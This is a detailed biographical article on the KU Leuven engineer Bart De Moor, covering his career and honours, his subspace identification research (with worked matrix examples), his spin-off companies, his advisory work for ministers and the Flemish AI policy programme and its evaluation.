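# Bart De Moor: systems theorist, science-policy adviser and commentator on AI in Flanders

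## Education, university career and honours

Bart De Moor, born on 12 July 1960 in Halle, near Brussels, is a Belgian engineer who has made his career at KU Leuven, the Dutch-language university in Leuven. His main field is system identification, the building of mathematical models of changing systems, such as chemical plants or rivers, from measurements of their inputs and outputs. He belongs to STADIUS, the division for dynamical systems, signal processing and data analytics in the university's Department of Electrical Engineering (ESAT). He has also advised ministers, co-founded companies and helped design the Flemish government's programme for artificial intelligence.

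Flanders, the Dutch-speaking northern region of federal Belgium, has its own parliament and a government led by a minister-president, which hold most powers over science and innovation policy. Every Belgian minister, federal or Flemish, has a "cabinet", a personal staff of political and policy advisers led by a head of cabinet. Academics can join a cabinet for a few years and then return to their university. De Moor did so more than once from 1991 onwards, so his university and political posts overlap.

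Much of the published record of De Moor's career comes from De Moor himself. *Bart Lodewijk René De Moor* (De Moor, 2024), a four-page CV, sets it out. Shorter biographies on the websites of the university and of learned societies cover the same material, but several of their dates disagree.

### From Leuven to Stanford

De Moor went to school in Alsemberg and then at the Sint-Jan Berchmanscollege in Brussels. From 1972 to 1983 he also studied percussion, piano and composition at the music academy in Alsemberg, and decades later he became chair of a foundation for the study of polyphonic music. He graduated in electrical engineering from KU Leuven in 1983, specialising in control theory, the study of how to steer a system through its inputs. He then did five years of doctoral work under Joos Vandewalle, funded by a grant from IWONL, a Belgian fund for research in industry and agriculture,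 and received his PhD in 1988.

KU Leuven's *Biography* dates De Moor's doctorate to 1983, which is almost certainly a mistake, since he received his engineering degree and started his doctoral grant that year. His CV and a 2009 conference biography, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Bart De Moor*, both date the engineering degree to 1983 and the doctorate to 1988.

De Moor won his first prize, the Leybold-Heraeus Prize, in 1986 for a report on science policy. According to KU Leuven's *Awards B. De Moor*, the report compared Belgium's position in scientific research and technological innovation with that of Japan and the United States. He won the prize two years before he finished his doctorate and five years before he first worked for a minister.

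After his PhD, De Moor was a visiting research associate in two departments at Stanford University. In electrical engineering he worked with Thomas Kailath, a specialist in linear systems and signal processing. In computer science he worked with Gene Golub, a numerical analyst who had helped to make the singular value decomposition practical to compute. This decomposition factorises a matrix to show how many independent patterns it contains and how strong each one is.

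De Moor's time with Golub had clear results. On 5 September 1989 he won first prize in the Leslie Fox competition, a numerical analysis contest held that year at Cambridge University, ahead of 16 other candidates. His paper dealt with the "restricted" singular value decomposition, a generalisation of the ordinary one, and appeared in a journal in 1991 with Golub as co-author. In December 1992 KU Leuven gave Golub an honorary doctorate, with De Moor as the sponsoring professor. The biographies mention no particular result from the months with Kailath, although almost everything De Moor did afterwards fits the combination of system theory and numerical algebra.

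The records also differ on the length of the stay. KU Leuven's biography gives 1988–1989, while De Moor's CV, the 2009 conference biography and Academia Europaea's *Bart De Moor* (2023) give 1988–1990. The longer period is better supported, since his next post began in 1990.

### Professor in Leuven

From 1990 to 1999, De Moor was a senior research associate of the FWO, the Flemish research foundation, which pays researchers to work at universities. He also advised ministers in 1991–1992 and 1994–1999, and his CV does not show how he divided his time. The CV also lists a 1992 visit to the "University of Minneapolis", presumably the University of Minnesota, without a host or a subject.

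De Moor continued his research while he was in politics. He had begun supervising doctoral students in 1991, and one of the first was Peter Van Overschee, who received his PhD in 1995 with a thesis on the theory, implementation and application of subspace identification. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Peter Van Overschee* lists De Moor as the adviser. De Moor is best known for subspace identification, a family of methods that find a model through matrix projections and decompositions, whereas older methods search over possible parameter values.

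De Moor dates his full professorship to 2000. *Bart De Moor*, his entry in the Flemish government's research portal FRIS, dates his membership of ESAT from 1 October 1999. On 8 July 2022, however, KU Leuven colleagues and former students celebrated his "30 years professor", which would put the start in 1992. The three dates could all be right if he held a junior or part-time teaching post during the FWO years and joined the university's own staff in the autumn of 1999. No appointment record confirms this, but it is the simplest explanation. The day's programme fairly reflects his work over the thirty years, with sessions on numerical algebra, bioinformatics, science and innovation policy, and companies founded by former students. A concert followed.

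He taught system theory and control, computer-aided control design, system identification and entrepreneurship. From 2010 to 2015 he was scientific director for medical information technology at iMinds, a Flemish research institute that later merged with the larger imec. Since 2016 he has been a guest professor in the department of information engineering and mathematics at the University of Siena, though the biographies contain little about this post beyond its title.

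### Vice-rector for international policy

In 2009 De Moor became KU Leuven's vice-rector for international policy, one of the professors who run the university together with the rector. According to a biography published in 2018 by AndLeuven, an event in the city, the office came with seats on the university's executive committee and academic council, and on the board of the Association KU Leuven, the network that links the university with other institutions of higher education. He also chaired the committee on internationalisation and development cooperation of the joint council of Flemish universities and university colleges.

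The most tangible result on record is the International School of Leuven, which De Moor co-founded and on whose board he sat from 2009 to 2014. Otherwise, the biographies list the seats and titles he held, but do not show what KU Leuven did differently abroad because he held the post.

Sources give three different end dates for the office. KU Leuven's biography gives 2012, while the 2024 CV lists 2013 under positions and 2014 under institutional responsibilities. The two functions most closely tied to the office, his seat on the university's board and his chairmanship of the Flemish committee, both ended in 2013, and the 2018 and 2023 biographies agree with that year. The 2014 date may be a copying error, since the next line of the CV, for the international school, has the same years.

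### Doctoral students and citations

De Moor has supervised an unusually high number of doctorates. The total was 82 in the 2018 biography, 85 in June 2023 and "more than 91" in KU Leuven's current biography. These totals presumably include theses with a second supervisor. He estimates that about 60 per cent of his former doctoral students work in industry, 30 per cent in academia and 10 per cent in government agencies. Two of the former students listed on the university's awards page won prizes for their dissertations. Frank Verstraete received a Leuven award for the exact sciences in 2005, and Ivan Markovsky received the 2008 Householder Award for the best dissertation in numerical linear algebra.

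According to his CV, De Moor also ranks 15th of all time among PhD advisers in mathematics on the Mathematics Genealogy Project's list. The project relies on users to submit students and corrections, so its ranking favours groups that report their doctorates diligently.

The citation figures are even less reliable. De Moor (2021), in *CV Bart De Moor*, gave 86,675 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 124, meaning 124 publications with at least 124 citations each. The CV of January 2024 gives 69,406 citations and an h-index of 116. Such totals normally rise, so either Google Scholar removed wrongly attributed papers from the profile or the CVs are misdated. There is some evidence of misdating, since the CV headed June 2021 includes an honour from 2022. Both CVs give the same count from Web of Science, a stricter database, of 21,482, so nobody had updated it. All the figures suggest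 that De Moor is very widely cited, but they are too unreliable for a precise comparison with anyone else.

### Fellowships and prizes

Three international societies have made De Moor a fellow, a grade of membership that a society reserves for people whose work it considers outstanding. Each fellowship comes with a one-line citation describing that work.

The IEEE, the largest professional body for electrical engineers, elected De Moor a fellow for his "contributions to algebraic and numerical methods for systems and control". His CVs date this to 2003, while the entry *Bart De Moor* in a database of computer-science authors and the biographies of 2018 and 2023 give 2004. The difference is probably because the IEEE elects fellows late in the year and the title takes effect on the following 1 January; the fellowship itself dates from 2004. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics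 (SIAM) followed in 2017, electing him a fellow for contributions to numerical multilinear algebra, which deals with arrays of numbers in more than two dimensions.

The third was the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), where a search committee looks for candidates worth nominating. IFAC elected De Moor for the period 2020–2023, in the same group as Stephen Boyd and Raffaello D'Andrea, and scheduled the presentation of the plaques for its 2023 congress in Yokohama. De Moor gives the date as 2022, which falls within that period. The full citation, on a KU Leuven page, covers systems theory and identification as well as the algebra, and names two applications, process control and bioinformatics. In chronological order, the citations show his work broadening from methods to applications.

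Two of De Moor's prizes for single papers matter most for his later career. In 1996 *Automatica*, IFAC's journal, gave its three-yearly award to a 1994 paper by Van Overschee and De Moor on subspace algorithms. The jury praised the method's usefulness, efficiency and direct influence on good practice. The IEEE Signal Processing Society gave its 1999 best paper award to Johan Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor for a 1997 article on checking and imposing stability in recurrent neural networks, which feed their own output back in as input. De Moor worked on the Flemish AI programme some twenty years later.

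Two later awards recognised De Moor's career as a whole. In November 2010 King Albert II presented him with the FWO's Excellence Prize, which the foundation gives every five years. In 2020 King Filip made him a Commander in the Order of Leopold, Belgium's oldest and highest order. The European Research Council, the European Union's fund for investigator-led research, also awarded him an Advanced Grant that year. These grants go to established researchers, and his funded "Back to the Roots", a project on the mathematics of system identification. Academia Europaea's *Bart De Moor* gives the grant's term as 2020–2025. A KU Leuven awards page dates both the grant and the order to 2021, while the other records give 2020.

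### The academies

De Moor belongs to two academies, and the dates of both memberships have been confused. The Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts (KVAB) awarded him a laureate prize in 1992, but he became a member of its Class of Technical Sciences in 2000. KVAB's *Members* and the December 2025 membership list in its *Jaarboek 2025* (2026) both give that year, and they are authoritative because the academy elects its own members.

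The conflicting dates look like products of data entry. KU Leuven's biography gives 2004 as the start of his membership. The university's staff page, *Teaching and Research*, dates a batch of memberships and board seats to January 2004, probably because somebody filled in the list that month. One of them is a seat on the board of the Flemish biotechnology institute, which De Moor elsewhere dates to 1995. STADIUS's *2020 Laureate of the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium* lists a start date in October 2023, despite the year in its title, and an end date of 1 January 1970, which is the zero point of many computer clocks and a common sign of an empty field.

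Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy whose members elect new members, lists De Moor in its informatics section as elected in 2023. His CV gives the year as 2022. Here too, the academy's own record is the better source.

### Status at the end of 2026

De Moor turned 65 on 12 July 2025. KU Leuven normally retires its professors at about that age. Its rules required the canon lawyer Rik Torfs to leave once he had passed 65, according to The Brussels Times' *Rik Torfs, Flanders’ best-known professor, retires from KU Leuven*. Under the same rule, De Moor would have become an emeritus professor by the end of 2026, most likely in the autumn of 2025.

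De Moor is probably emeritus, but this is inferred only from his age and the university's rule, without direct confirmation. KU Leuven's staff page lists him as "Full Professor" from 2000 to "now", but the page is undated and some of its contents are many years old. The online list of the academy (KVAB) gives his title as "Prof. dr.", while a number of colleagues have "Em. prof.". However, the chemist Frans De Schryver, a member since 1989 and now an honorary one, is also still listed as "Prof. dr.". KVAB counted De Moor among its ordinary members in December 2025, but emeritus professors can also be ordinary members. One example is the physicist Staf Van Tendeloo, who became emeritus ten years earlier.

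## Research on system identification and the companies founded from it

An engineer who wants to control a chemical plant or a river needs a model that predicts how it will respond. In principle, the engineer can derive one from the laws of physics, but for many processes this takes a lot of work and produces equations too complicated for designing a controller. System identification takes less work because it builds the model from measurements of the system's input and output. For a river, the input u might be the position of a sluice gate and the output y the water level downstream.

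De Moor's best-known work deals with linear state-space models, which have this form:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k) + v(k)

Here k counts the time steps, and w and v are random noise. The state x(k) is a list of n numbers containing everything about the system's past that matters for its future. For a car on a straight road, position and speed might be enough. The number n is the order of the model. Matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, C how it shows up in the measurements, and D any effect of an input on the output within the same time step. The task is to find n and the four matrices from u and y alone.

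The states are not measured, so both they and the matrices are unknown, and because they multiply each other, the equations are nonlinear. The older prediction-error methods, whose theory owes most to the Swedish engineer Lennart Ljung, start from a guess at the matrices, check how well the resulting model predicts the outputs, and adjust the guess step by step. This search can converge slowly or stop at a local minimum, a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Subspace identification first estimates the states directly from the data. The equations are then linear in A, B, C and D, and can be solved by ordinary least squares.

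### The N4SID algorithm

Van Overschee and De Moor (1994) presented two algorithms of this kind in *N4SID*. The name is short for "numerical algorithms for subspace state space system identification", and they wanted people to read it like a Californian licence plate, as "enforce it". A year later, *A Unifying Theorem for Three Subspace System Identification Algorithms* (Van Overschee and De Moor, 1995) set out the reasoning more compactly, in four steps.

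1. **Stack the data.** The user picks a window length i, larger than the order the model is likely to need. The first column of the data matrix holds the measurements from the first 2i time steps, the second column starts one step later, and so on. A matrix with this sliding pattern is a Hankel matrix. The upper half of each column counts as the past and the lower half as the future. This gives three blocks: P (past inputs and outputs), U (future inputs) and F (future outputs).

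2. **Project.** Least squares finds the combination L₁P + L₂U that best predicts F. The algorithm keeps only the first term, O = L₁P, which is the part of the future outputs that the past explains once the effect of the future inputs is gone. Geometrically this is an oblique projection. The past can influence the future only through the state, so O is the product of two matrices, Γ and X. X has one state in each column, and Γ stacks C, CA, CA² and so on.

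3. **Take the singular value decomposition.** Each state consists of n numbers, so O has rank n and exactly n singular values that differ from zero. Counting them gives the order of the model. Splitting the decomposition into a left and a right half gives Γ and X.

4. **Solve for the matrices.** Moving the border between past and future by one time step and repeating the projection gives the states one step later. Now x(k), x(k+1), u(k) and y(k) are all available, and one least-squares calculation gives A, B, C and D. What is left over is an estimate of the noise.

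The states come out in arbitrary coordinates. Any invertible change of coordinates changes the matrices but not the system's behaviour, so the individual numbers in x(k) need not have a physical meaning. Statistically, the states equal the estimates of a bank of Kalman filters. A Kalman filter is the standard tool for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, but it normally requires the model in advance. The central result behind N4SID is that the same estimates can be computed from the data without a model.

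The theory requires that the inputs vary enough to excite all of the system's behaviour, that the record be long, and that the inputs be unrelated to the noise. The last condition fails when a feedback controller is already running, because the controller passes the noise in the outputs back to the inputs. The simplest version of the fourth step can also leave a systematic error that does not vanish with more data. A more complicated version removes this error.

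De Moor was one of several people who developed subspace identification. Wallace Larimore in the United States and Michel Verhaegen in the Netherlands developed their own algorithms, and the 1995 theorem showed that all three methods use the same projection and differ only in how they weight it. *Subspace Identification for Linear Systems* (Van Overschee and De Moor, 1996) traces the first ideas in the Leuven work to De Moor's 1988 thesis and the unified, robust algorithms to Van Overschee's 1995 thesis.

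### A worked example

A system without inputs or noise shows the core of the method. Suppose that the outputs are 2, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.125. They fill a 3-by-3 Hankel matrix:

```
2      0      0.5
0      0.5    0
0.5    0      0.125
```

The third row is a quarter of the first, so the matrix has rank 2. Two of its singular values (2.125, 0.5 and 0) are nonzero, so the model has order 2. The relation between the first and third rows also gives the rule behind the data, y(k+2) = 0.25 y(k).

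The matrices follow from the decomposition. Its two relevant patterns are proportional to (4, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Placed side by side as columns, they form Γ, with rows (4, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Since Γ stacks C, CA and CA², multiplying any row by A must give the next one. Only one matrix does this:

```
A =  0    0.25
     1    0
```

C is the first row of Γ, (4, 0), and with the starting state (0.5, 0) the model reproduces all five outputs. The eigenvalues of A are 0.5 and −0.5. The first corresponds to a component of the signal that halves at every step, and the second to one that halves and changes sign. The two components add up to 2, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.125.

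If a measurement error turns the third output into 0.6, the singular values become about 2.18, 0.6 and 0.05. None is zero, so strictly speaking the order is 3. The user has to judge that 0.05 is noise and keep the two dominant values. Choosing the order from real data always requires such a judgement, although a long record averages out much of the noise.

Dropping the smallest singular value also gives a matrix that is no longer a Hankel matrix, although it is the nearest one of rank 2. The third output occurs three times in the matrix, and it is now about 0.59 in two corners and 0.6 in the centre. No single series of outputs matches both values, so the best approximation of the matrix is not the same as the best approximation of the data.

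### What the method gained and what it gave up

Subspace identification needs no starting guess or iteration, so it cannot get stuck at a local minimum or fail to converge. It uses only standard matrix decompositions, which have fast and reliable software, and it handles systems with many inputs and outputs without special preparation. Ljung, the leading figure of the rival approach, wrote in 1991 that the value of such methods remained to be established. Two years later he called their development "the most exciting thing that has happened to system identification" in about five years. Van Overschee and De Moor quoted that sentence at the head of their book's first chapter.

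The book also describes an industrial test on a production line for glass tubes. The engineers varied two inputs at random, recorded the diameter and thickness of the tubes, identified a model from these data alone and designed a controller with it. The controller halved the variance of the diameter and brought the average diameter and thickness to their targets. It did not reduce the variance of the thickness, but the specifications did not require this. KU Leuven's *Research* lists later applications to a urea plant, a production line for capsules and several Belgian river basins.

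Subspace methods do not minimise the distance between the model's outputs and the measured ones, so, as the example shows, they cannot guarantee the best least-squares fit. Van Overschee and De Moor admitted in 1996 that there were "missing links" in the theory on this point, and suggested using subspace models as starting values for the iterative methods. The two approaches therefore complement each other in practice, although an iterative search can end at a local minimum even from a good starting point.

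A related problem occurs in De Moor's other main generalisation of the singular value decomposition, for which SIAM made him a fellow. It applies to arrays with three or more directions, such as patients, genes and points in time. In 2000 Lieven De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle published a multilinear singular value decomposition for such arrays. It unfolds the array into an ordinary matrix along each direction and decomposes each matrix. This gives a set of patterns for every direction and a smaller "core" array that shows how strongly each combination of patterns occurs. In a matrix, each row pattern pairs with exactly one column pattern, but in arrays with more directions a pattern generally combines with several others. Dropping the weakest patterns gives a good approximation of such an array, but usually not the best one.

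### "Back to the Roots"

De Moor's European Research Council project, *Back to the Roots*, addressed the lack of guarantees in iterative methods. KU Leuven dates the project from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025 and lists questions that these methods leave open, including where the algorithm converged and whether the model is unique and reproducible. The title refers to mathematical rigour and to the roots of equations.

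The main idea was already in print when the project began. De Moor (2020), in *Least squares optimal realisation of autonomous LTI systems is an eigenvalue problem*, considered the simplest class of models, with one output and no inputs. If the measured series fits no model of the chosen order, the method changes the measurements as little as possible until they fit one. The "misfit" is the sum of the squared changes, and the best model has the smallest misfit.

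The first derivatives of the misfit are all zero at every minimum. For these models, the conditions are polynomial equations in the model coefficients a₁ to aₙ and some auxiliary unknowns. The auxiliary unknowns occur only to the first power, so one can collect them in a vector z and write the system as M(a) z = 0, where the entries of the matrix M are polynomials in the coefficients. In an ordinary eigenvalue problem, one looks for the values of a single number at which a matrix loses rank. Here one looks for the values of several numbers at once, and the matrix is usually not square. Mathematicians call this a multiparameter eigenvalue problem. Its solutions include every minimum, so one computes them all, discards those with complex numbers, calculates the misfit of the rest and picks the solution with the smallest misfit, which gives the best possible model of that order.

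A small case from Lagauw, Vanpoucke and De Moor (2024), in *Exact Characterization of the Global Optima of Least Squares Realization*, shows how this works. The data are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model is y(k+1) = −a y(k). The conditions reduce to one equation of the seventh degree:

2a⁷ − 5a⁶ + 12a⁵ − a⁴ + 6a³ + 3a² + 3 = 0

It has a single real root, a ≈ −0.676. The best model therefore multiplies the output by 0.676 at each step, and the adjusted data are about 4.12, 2.78, 1.88 and 1.27.

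For larger cases, the Leuven group multiplies the equations by powers of the unknowns and places the results in a very large "block Macaulay" matrix. The vectors that this matrix sends to zero have the same shifting structure as Γ in the worked example, so comparing rows with the next ones again gives the solutions. In 2019, Vermeersch and De Moor's *Globally Optimal Least-Squares ARMA Model Identification Is an Eigenvalue Problem* extended the approach to ARMA models, which are common in time-series analysis and treat the data as the result of unobserved random shocks.

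Two mathematicians in Ljubljana and one in Eindhoven tested the idea independently. In *Numerical methods for rectangular multiparameter eigenvalue problems*, Hochstenbach, Košir and Plestenjak (2022) confirmed that it finds all the candidate solutions. In one ARMA example with 12 data points, the exact method reached a squared error of 13.85, against 14.39 for Matlab's standard routine. They also replaced the block Macaulay matrices with much smaller ones. Even with these, a second-order model without inputs took 0.015 seconds for four data points and 32.5 seconds for twelve, with 1,683 candidate solutions. They reported no results for third-order models, which they considered too large.

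The Leuven group has since made it feasible to fit third-order models. Lagauw and colleagues derived a more compact version of M. For 200 data points and order 15, its coefficient matrices measure 185 by 171, compared with 2,975 by 2,961 in the 2020 version. But the number of candidates still grows quickly. In *Incorporating Fixed-Pole Information in the Data-Driven Least Squares Realization Problem*, Vermeersch, Lagauw and De Moor (2025) fitted a third-order model to 15 data points and had to sort through 6,466 solutions. By comparison, De Moor's group has worked on the Belgian electricity grid with data from 3,000 transformers, measured every 15 minutes for five years, or about 175,000 readings per transformer.

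The same experiment suggests that the best fit to the data may not be what an engineer wants. Vermeersch and colleagues generated 50 noisy series at each of five noise levels from a known system. They compared the exact, unrestricted fit with one in which they fixed two of the system's three poles (the eigenvalues of A) at their true values. The unrestricted fit was necessarily closer to the noisy measurements, but the restricted fit was closer to the true signal because the unrestricted one had partly fitted the noise. Fixing the two poles also cut the number of candidates to 37. The smallest misfit is thus guaranteed only for the given data and chosen order, and prior knowledge of the system can be more useful than that guarantee.

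After the grant ended, *Rectangular Multispectral Perturbation Theory* (Vermeersch, De and De Moor, 2026) worked out how sensitive the solutions are to rounding and small changes in the data. In its identification example, the best model tended to be among the least sensitive solutions. If this holds generally, software could look for those solutions first and skip most of the others, but so far it is an incidental finding. As of 2026, the exact method covers short series and low-order models, mostly without measured inputs, whereas N4SID handles long records with many inputs and outputs. "Back to the Roots" has answered the theoretical question for a narrow class of models but has not replaced subspace identification in practice.

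### The companies

De Moor has ten spin-offs, companies founded to use knowledge from the university, but web pages about him give different totals. KU Leuven's staff page gives ten in one passage and six in another, which comes from an older text. Academia Europaea gives eight, leaving out Data4s and Silicos. KU Leuven's *Policy Work of Bart De Moor* also gives eight but names only seven, leaving out Timeseer.ai.

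IPCOS, which works on industrial process control, has the clearest connection with subspace identification. In the preface to their 1996 book, Van Overschee and De Moor thanked three people at Setpoint-IPCOS in the Netherlands, whose feedback had changed their view of identification from real data. A business of that name therefore existed before or alongside any Leuven spin-off. A later merger with a Leuven company would explain why De Moor counts IPCOS among his own companies, but his CV does not describe how it was founded. IPCOS's management later bought the company.

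TrendMiner also serves the process industry, with software that searches a plant's measurements for patterns. The older list has the same description for a company called D-square, which was evidently TrendMiner's original name. The German company Software AG bought TrendMiner.

Cartagenia came from the group's work in bioinformatics and made software for analysing genomic data. Agilent, an American maker of laboratory instruments, bought it. A June 2017 news item from STADIUS describes Herman Verrelst, a former member of the division, as Cartagenia's founder. Verrelst had spent the preceding years in Silicon Valley and was returning to Belgium to lead the diagnostics company Biocartis.

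De Moor calls himself a co-founder of these companies, but his CV lists no executive post at any of them. Some of his former doctoral students became chief executives of start-ups and spin-offs, according to KU Leuven's programme for the 2022 celebration. De Moor led the research group and helped set up the companies, and he later became chairman of an investment fund, the Capricorn Digital Growth Fund.

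De Moor's own biographies are the source for the sales above and for what happened to the other seven companies. In June 2023 he said that seven of his eight companies were still active, but did not name the exception.

| Company | Business | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and Mobility Leuven | Traffic models and advice | No sale or closure reported |
| Data4s | Detection of fraud with mobile phones, credit cards and taxes | Norkom bought it; it later passed to BAE Systems |
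| Silicos | Drug discovery by computer | Closed |
| UgenTec | Automated analysis of PCR tests, which detect genetic material | Summa Investments bought it in 2022 |
| LindaCare | Remote monitoring of patients | No sale or closure reported |
| Aspect Analytics | Software for mass spectrometry imaging, which maps molecules in tissue | No sale or closure reported |
| Timeseer.ai | Monitoring of time series in the process industry | No sale or closure reported |

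## Work for governments, the Flemish AI programme and board positions

De Moor first worked for a minister in 1991, three years after his doctorate, and last did so in about 2007. He served mainly under three Christian Democrats, Wivina Demeester, Luc Van den Brande and Yves Leterme. KU Leuven's page on his policy work lists him as head of cabinet in all three periods, but that is probably an overstatement for the second.

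### In ministers' cabinets

De Moor was about thirty when he became head of cabinet to Demeester, then the federal minister for science policy, in 1991. He held the post until 1992, the year Demeester moved to the Flemish government. According to Academia Europaea, he also worked for her there, and for the federal prime minister Wilfried Martens. Its biography gives 1991 to 1999 as one continuous period, but his CV lists no cabinet post between 1992 and 1994. None of these biographies credits him with a particular law or institution from the Demeester years.

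From 1994 to 1999 De Moor worked for Van den Brande, the minister-president of Flanders. KU Leuven's staff page gives his title as "main science advisor", which is more plausible than head of cabinet because he continued his research in those years. In 1995 he joined the board of VIB, the Flemish institute for biotechnology, which was founded in this period. In 1999 he co-founded Technopolis, a science centre for children, and was secretary of its board until 2015. The biographies do not describe his part in the minister-president's decisions about either institution.

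De Moor headed Minister-President Leterme's cabinet for social and economic policy. His biographies variously date the post to 2005–2007, 2006–2008 and 2007–2009. Only the first dates, from Academia Europaea, fit Leterme's term as minister-president of Flanders, which ran from July 2004 to June 2007, when Kris Peeters succeeded him. De Moor also took on two other chairmanships in 2007, which is consistent with his having left the cabinet that year. He could have stayed on for a while under Peeters, but none of the biographies mentions Peeters.

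### Funding agencies and assessment panels

Until 2015, De Moor chaired two bodies that distributed research money. The Hercules Foundation paid for scientific infrastructure in Flanders until it merged with the FWO, and KU Leuven's industrial research fund supports research with commercial potential. By 2015 he had co-founded several companies of the kind such a fund is meant to produce.

The Council of the European Union appointed him to the European Statistical Governance Advisory Board, where he served from 2018 to 2022. The board advises the European Commission on Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and on the wider European statistical system.

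He chaired the panels that assessed teaching and research in Dutch electrical engineering departments between 2010 and 2012, and later chaired a Finnish committee on university research policy. From 2013 to 2020 he helped choose the winners of the European Research Council's starting grants in computer science, a different scheme from the one that funded "Back to the Roots". In 2016, before he began work on the Flemish AI programme, he joined the scientific advisory board of a comparable Swedish one, a large programme on autonomous systems financed by the Wallenberg foundation.

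### How the Flemish AI programme works

The Flemish government approved its AI policy plan in 2019, with a budget of 32 million euros a year. De Moor explained the plan in a chapter of *AI als aanjager van verandering* (Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle, 2023), a report published by the Flemish academy, KVAB. It has three parts:

- Research receives 12 million euros a year, through the Flanders AI Research Program (FAIR).
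- Companies that develop innovative AI applications can apply for grants from a further 15 million. VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and entrepreneurship, distributes this money.
- Supporting measures receive 5 million. They include VAIA, the Flemish AI Academy for continuing education, and the Knowledge Centre Data and Society, which advises on legal, ethical and social questions. The same budget covers outreach, such as the citizen-science programme "amai!".

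The government commissioned an evaluation of the plan's first period from the consultancy Technopolis, which is unrelated to the science centre of the same name. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) describes FAIR's work in its summary as strategic basic research. On the usual nine-step scale from a scientific principle to a proven product, the work covers steps two to four, roughly from the first concept to a test in the laboratory. The five Flemish universities, four research centres (imec, VIB, VITO and Flanders Make) and Sirris, a technology centre for industry, took part in FAIR, which imec coordinated. FAIR received about 55 million euros in its first period and spent 73 per cent of it on staff.

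The first phase, from 2019 to 2023, combined broad research questions, called "grand challenges", with "use cases", in which researchers applied their methods to a practical problem. There are now more than 30 use cases in health, energy and the environment, industry, and society, including AI in intensive care, the smart electricity grid and public employment services. The use cases also serve to show other organisations what AI can do.

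The second phase runs from 2024 to 2028 and has two research challenges. The larger one, AI-driven data science, aims to support complex decisions with data. The other, "situated AI", deals with partly or fully autonomous systems that cooperate in real time with each other and with people. Both must meet common criteria, such as using little data and energy. The Flemish institute for agriculture, fisheries and food research joined for this phase, bringing the number of institutions to eleven. *Conceptnota voor nieuwe regelgeving* (De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by five members of the Flemish Parliament, puts the number of researchers at 300.

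De Moor calls himself "scientific architect and coordinator" of the programme since 2018. His part in the design is clear enough, since he writes about it in the first person plural, but his role as coordinator is less clear. The evaluation names imec as coordinator of the research and credits FAIR's programme director, whom it does not name, with a leading role in getting the groups to work together. No source distinguishes De Moor's ideas from those of the other designers.

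### The paradox of stating the problem

While designing the first phase, De Moor and his colleagues talked to organisations that might use AI. They "without exception" wanted more of it, but many could not say exactly what problem it should solve. De Moor calls this the paradox of "vraagarticulatie", or articulating the question. He blames the users' lack of technical vocabulary and the vagueness of the term AI, which covers many different problems and techniques. Some users also expected miracle solutions.

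A hospital, for example, may want AI to relieve its nurses. Researchers can do little with that request until somebody decides what the system should predict, from which records, and which mistakes the hospital could tolerate. Ward staff usually do not realise that these decisions are needed, and the researchers are not familiar with the ward.

The observation is plausible, but De Moor does not say how many organisations he and his colleagues spoke to or how they chose them. Poor digitalisation may be another obstacle. In their evaluation, Van der Graaf and colleagues found that most Flemish companies were not yet digitally mature enough for AI, and that companies had not used all the money in some of VLAIO's schemes. A company with poor digital records cannot use AI even if it states its problem perfectly. Both explanations may be true, but the first calls for training and advice, and the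 second for basic digitalisation.

Since 2019, chatbots have also made it possible for people to describe a task to an AI system in ordinary language. De Roo and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of Flemings had used or tried generative AI in 2025. Not knowing the jargon is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but an organisation still has to decide which task is worth automating and how to judge the result.

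### What VAIA does about it

De Moor presents VAIA as central to solving the paradox. VLAIO's tailored information programmes and the use cases in FAIR serve the same purpose. VAIA develops courses with universities, companies and other training providers, which handle enrolments and teaching rooms. It also finds experts and examples for courses that others organise. In 2025 its website listed 297 courses and other learning opportunities.

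The number of participants in VAIA's jointly developed courses rose from 282 in 2021 to 7,960 in 2024, according to a written parliamentary question by Inge Brocken, which minister-president Matthias Diependaele answered (Brocken and Diependaele, *Vlaamse AI Academie (VAIA)*, 2025). VAIA also trains trainers. In September 2024 it taught instructors at Syntra, a vocational training network, about generative AI, and they then added the subject to courses with 1,445 students.

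Of 3,577 provisional enrolments between January and mid-May 2025, 2,357 were for *Elements of AI*, a general introduction, and 819 were for an online course on AI in healthcare. The courses closest to De Moor's paradox teach companies how to gain a competitive advantage with AI, use it in construction or draw up a strategy for generative AI. Together they had 191 enrolments, although this count leaves out some sessions.

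The questions VAIA receives are consistent with this. It recorded 363 from the start of 2024, and 46 per cent came from people looking for a course, an expert or, less often, learning material. Half of the 363 came from training providers, and 11 per cent from companies and other organisations that wanted to train their staff. VAIA thus reaches many beginners and helps the people who teach them. That may eventually help organisations to state their problems, but enrolment figures cannot show whether it does. Van der Graaf and colleagues did not evaluate VAIA's effect on professionals' knowledge, and the government excluded course quality from the next evaluation.

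### De Moor's account and the evaluation

In his 2023 chapter, De Moor wrote that FAIR's first phase had received an "extremely positive" assessment from its international advisory board and from an independent committee of international experts. He regretted that the Flemish government had nevertheless kept the budget of the whole AI programme unchanged for 2024. He wrote, without giving figures, that neighbouring countries and regions were spending considerably more.

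The evaluation largely supports him on the quality of the research. Van der Graaf and colleagues judged the work to be of high quality, often among the best internationally, and their expert panel thought that FAIR had achieved more than the same institutions would have with separate funding. The researchers attracted outside funding worth 2.5 times the subsidy in 2020 and 3.4 times in 2022, though little of it came from companies. However, the analysis of quality covers only the first two and a half years. The evaluators also found that international cooperation was limited and that some of the software "toolboxes" were little more than collections of code.

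The plan as a whole did less well. Its stated aim was to stimulate digitalisation and the use of AI in Flemish business, but the evaluators found no clear effect. VLAIO's activities had reached several thousand companies, yet an annual survey showed hardly any increase in AI use between 2021 and 2022. The evaluators admitted that one year is too short for a firm conclusion. More seriously, they criticised the plan's design. It had no measurable targets, its goals were so broad that they were easy to reach, and its three parts worked largely separately, with too few links to carry research results into companies.

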